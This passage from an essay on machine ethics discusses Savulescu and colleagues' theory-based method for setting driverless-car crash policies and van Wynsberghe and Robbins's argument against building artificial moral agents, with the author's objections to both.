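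Savulescu and colleagues apply this to driverless cars using three theories. The first is a strict Kantian view, on which everyone counts equally and nobody may trade one person's life for another's. The second is utilitarianism. The third is contractualism, on which the right rule is the one people would choose if they did not know who they would be in the crash. Suppose a car must kill either one person or five. Someone who could equally be any of the six has a five in six chance of survival if the car saves the five, and one in six if it saves the one, so they would choose to save the five. The table shows whether each theory allows a feature of the victims to affect whom the car saves.

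| Feature | Public | Kantian | Utilitarian | Contractualist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Age | Yes | No | Yes | Perhaps, if the gap is large |
| Sex | Yes | No | No | No |
| Disability | Yes, in a separate study | No | Depends on its effect on well-being | Perhaps, if severe |

They conclude that cars should ignore people's sex, that there is a strong case for saving the larger number of people, and that age and disability need more research and discussion. In another study they cite, 107 of 109 people chose to save five lives rather than one, and the other two wanted to toss a coin.

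The weakest part of this procedure is the choice of theories. The Kantian view loses two to one on numbers, but a panel of one utilitarian and two strict Kantians would have produced the opposite result. Savulescu and colleagues recommend using theories that philosophers take seriously, but admit that they have no ready method for cases where only some of those theories support a popular opinion. Engineers are likely to need guidance most in those cases.

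The laundering may also be harder than it looks. They judged the Moral Machine's results to be fairly free of framing effects, partly because pictures and written descriptions produced the same answers. But Bigman and Gray had already found that most people stopped favouring women once they could choose equal treatment. The mistake would do no harm here, because all three theories reject sex as a reason. The preference for saving more lives, which does affect the policy, held up much better in Bigman and Gray's test.

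Engineers would have a limited but useful part in this procedure: they could explain what a car can detect and whether a policy is workable, and their moral opinions would count alongside everyone else's. Savulescu and colleagues also want someone to record what the cars do and check it against the theories, which might catch a threshold like the one Ines chose.

### The case against moral machines

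All these proposals assume that someone should give the machine moral guidance. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, argue that nobody has given a good reason to build machines that reason about morality, and that companies should not sell them until somebody does.

A common argument for building machines that make moral decisions is that they are inevitable, because robots are moving into hospitals and armies. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that a machine can work where lives are at stake without making moral decisions. Their example is Corti, an AI system that listens to emergency calls and warns the operator that a caller may be describing a heart attack. The operator still decides what to do.

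Critics also reject the argument that robots need moral reasoning to stop them from hurting people. Engineers already make lawnmowers safer with guards and lift doors safer with sensors. If a robot is too complex to predict, its owner can restrict where it works. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, can make surprising moves safely because it can only make them on a board. The critics also think it inconsistent to say that robots need moral reasoning because they are unpredictable, and then to expect that reasoning to make the public trust them.

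Some machine ethicists hope that robots will reason better than people about moral questions, since robots do not get tired or angry. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that nobody could confirm this without already knowing the right answers, and that people who leave moral decisions to machines may lose the ability to make such decisions themselves. They would rather engineers built robots that are safe and called them "safe robots", because the word "moral" may lead users to believe that a robot cares about them.

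This argument is persuasive for lawnmowers, where a guard protects the user with little inconvenience to anyone, but less so where one kind of safety conflicts with another, or with somebody's freedom. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins describe a woman who has been drinking at home and tries to escape a violent partner by car, but the car's breathalyser stops it from starting. They use the case to show how hard it is to program the right response. Yet the breathalyser is the kind of simple safety device they recommend elsewhere, and it traps her because it blocks the car whatever her reason for driving.

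They could reply that the car should connect her to someone who can unlock it. That would often be a good solution, and it fits the evidence that the public prefers machines to advise rather than decide. It works for Corti and for a patient who refuses a tablet, because there is time to ask somebody. In the last half-second before a crash there is no time to ask, so the car will behave as its designers built it to, whether they call that ethics or safety.

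Van Wynsberghe and Robbins's proposed ban would also be easy to avoid. It covers the sale of robots that companies claim have ethical reasoning skills, so a manufacturer could drop the claim and sell the same robot. This would satisfy their objection to misleading language but leave the robot's decisions unchanged. General-purpose AI models are a harder problem still. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins's main answer to unpredictable machines was to restrict the settings in which they are used, but companies sell these models for use in almost any setting.
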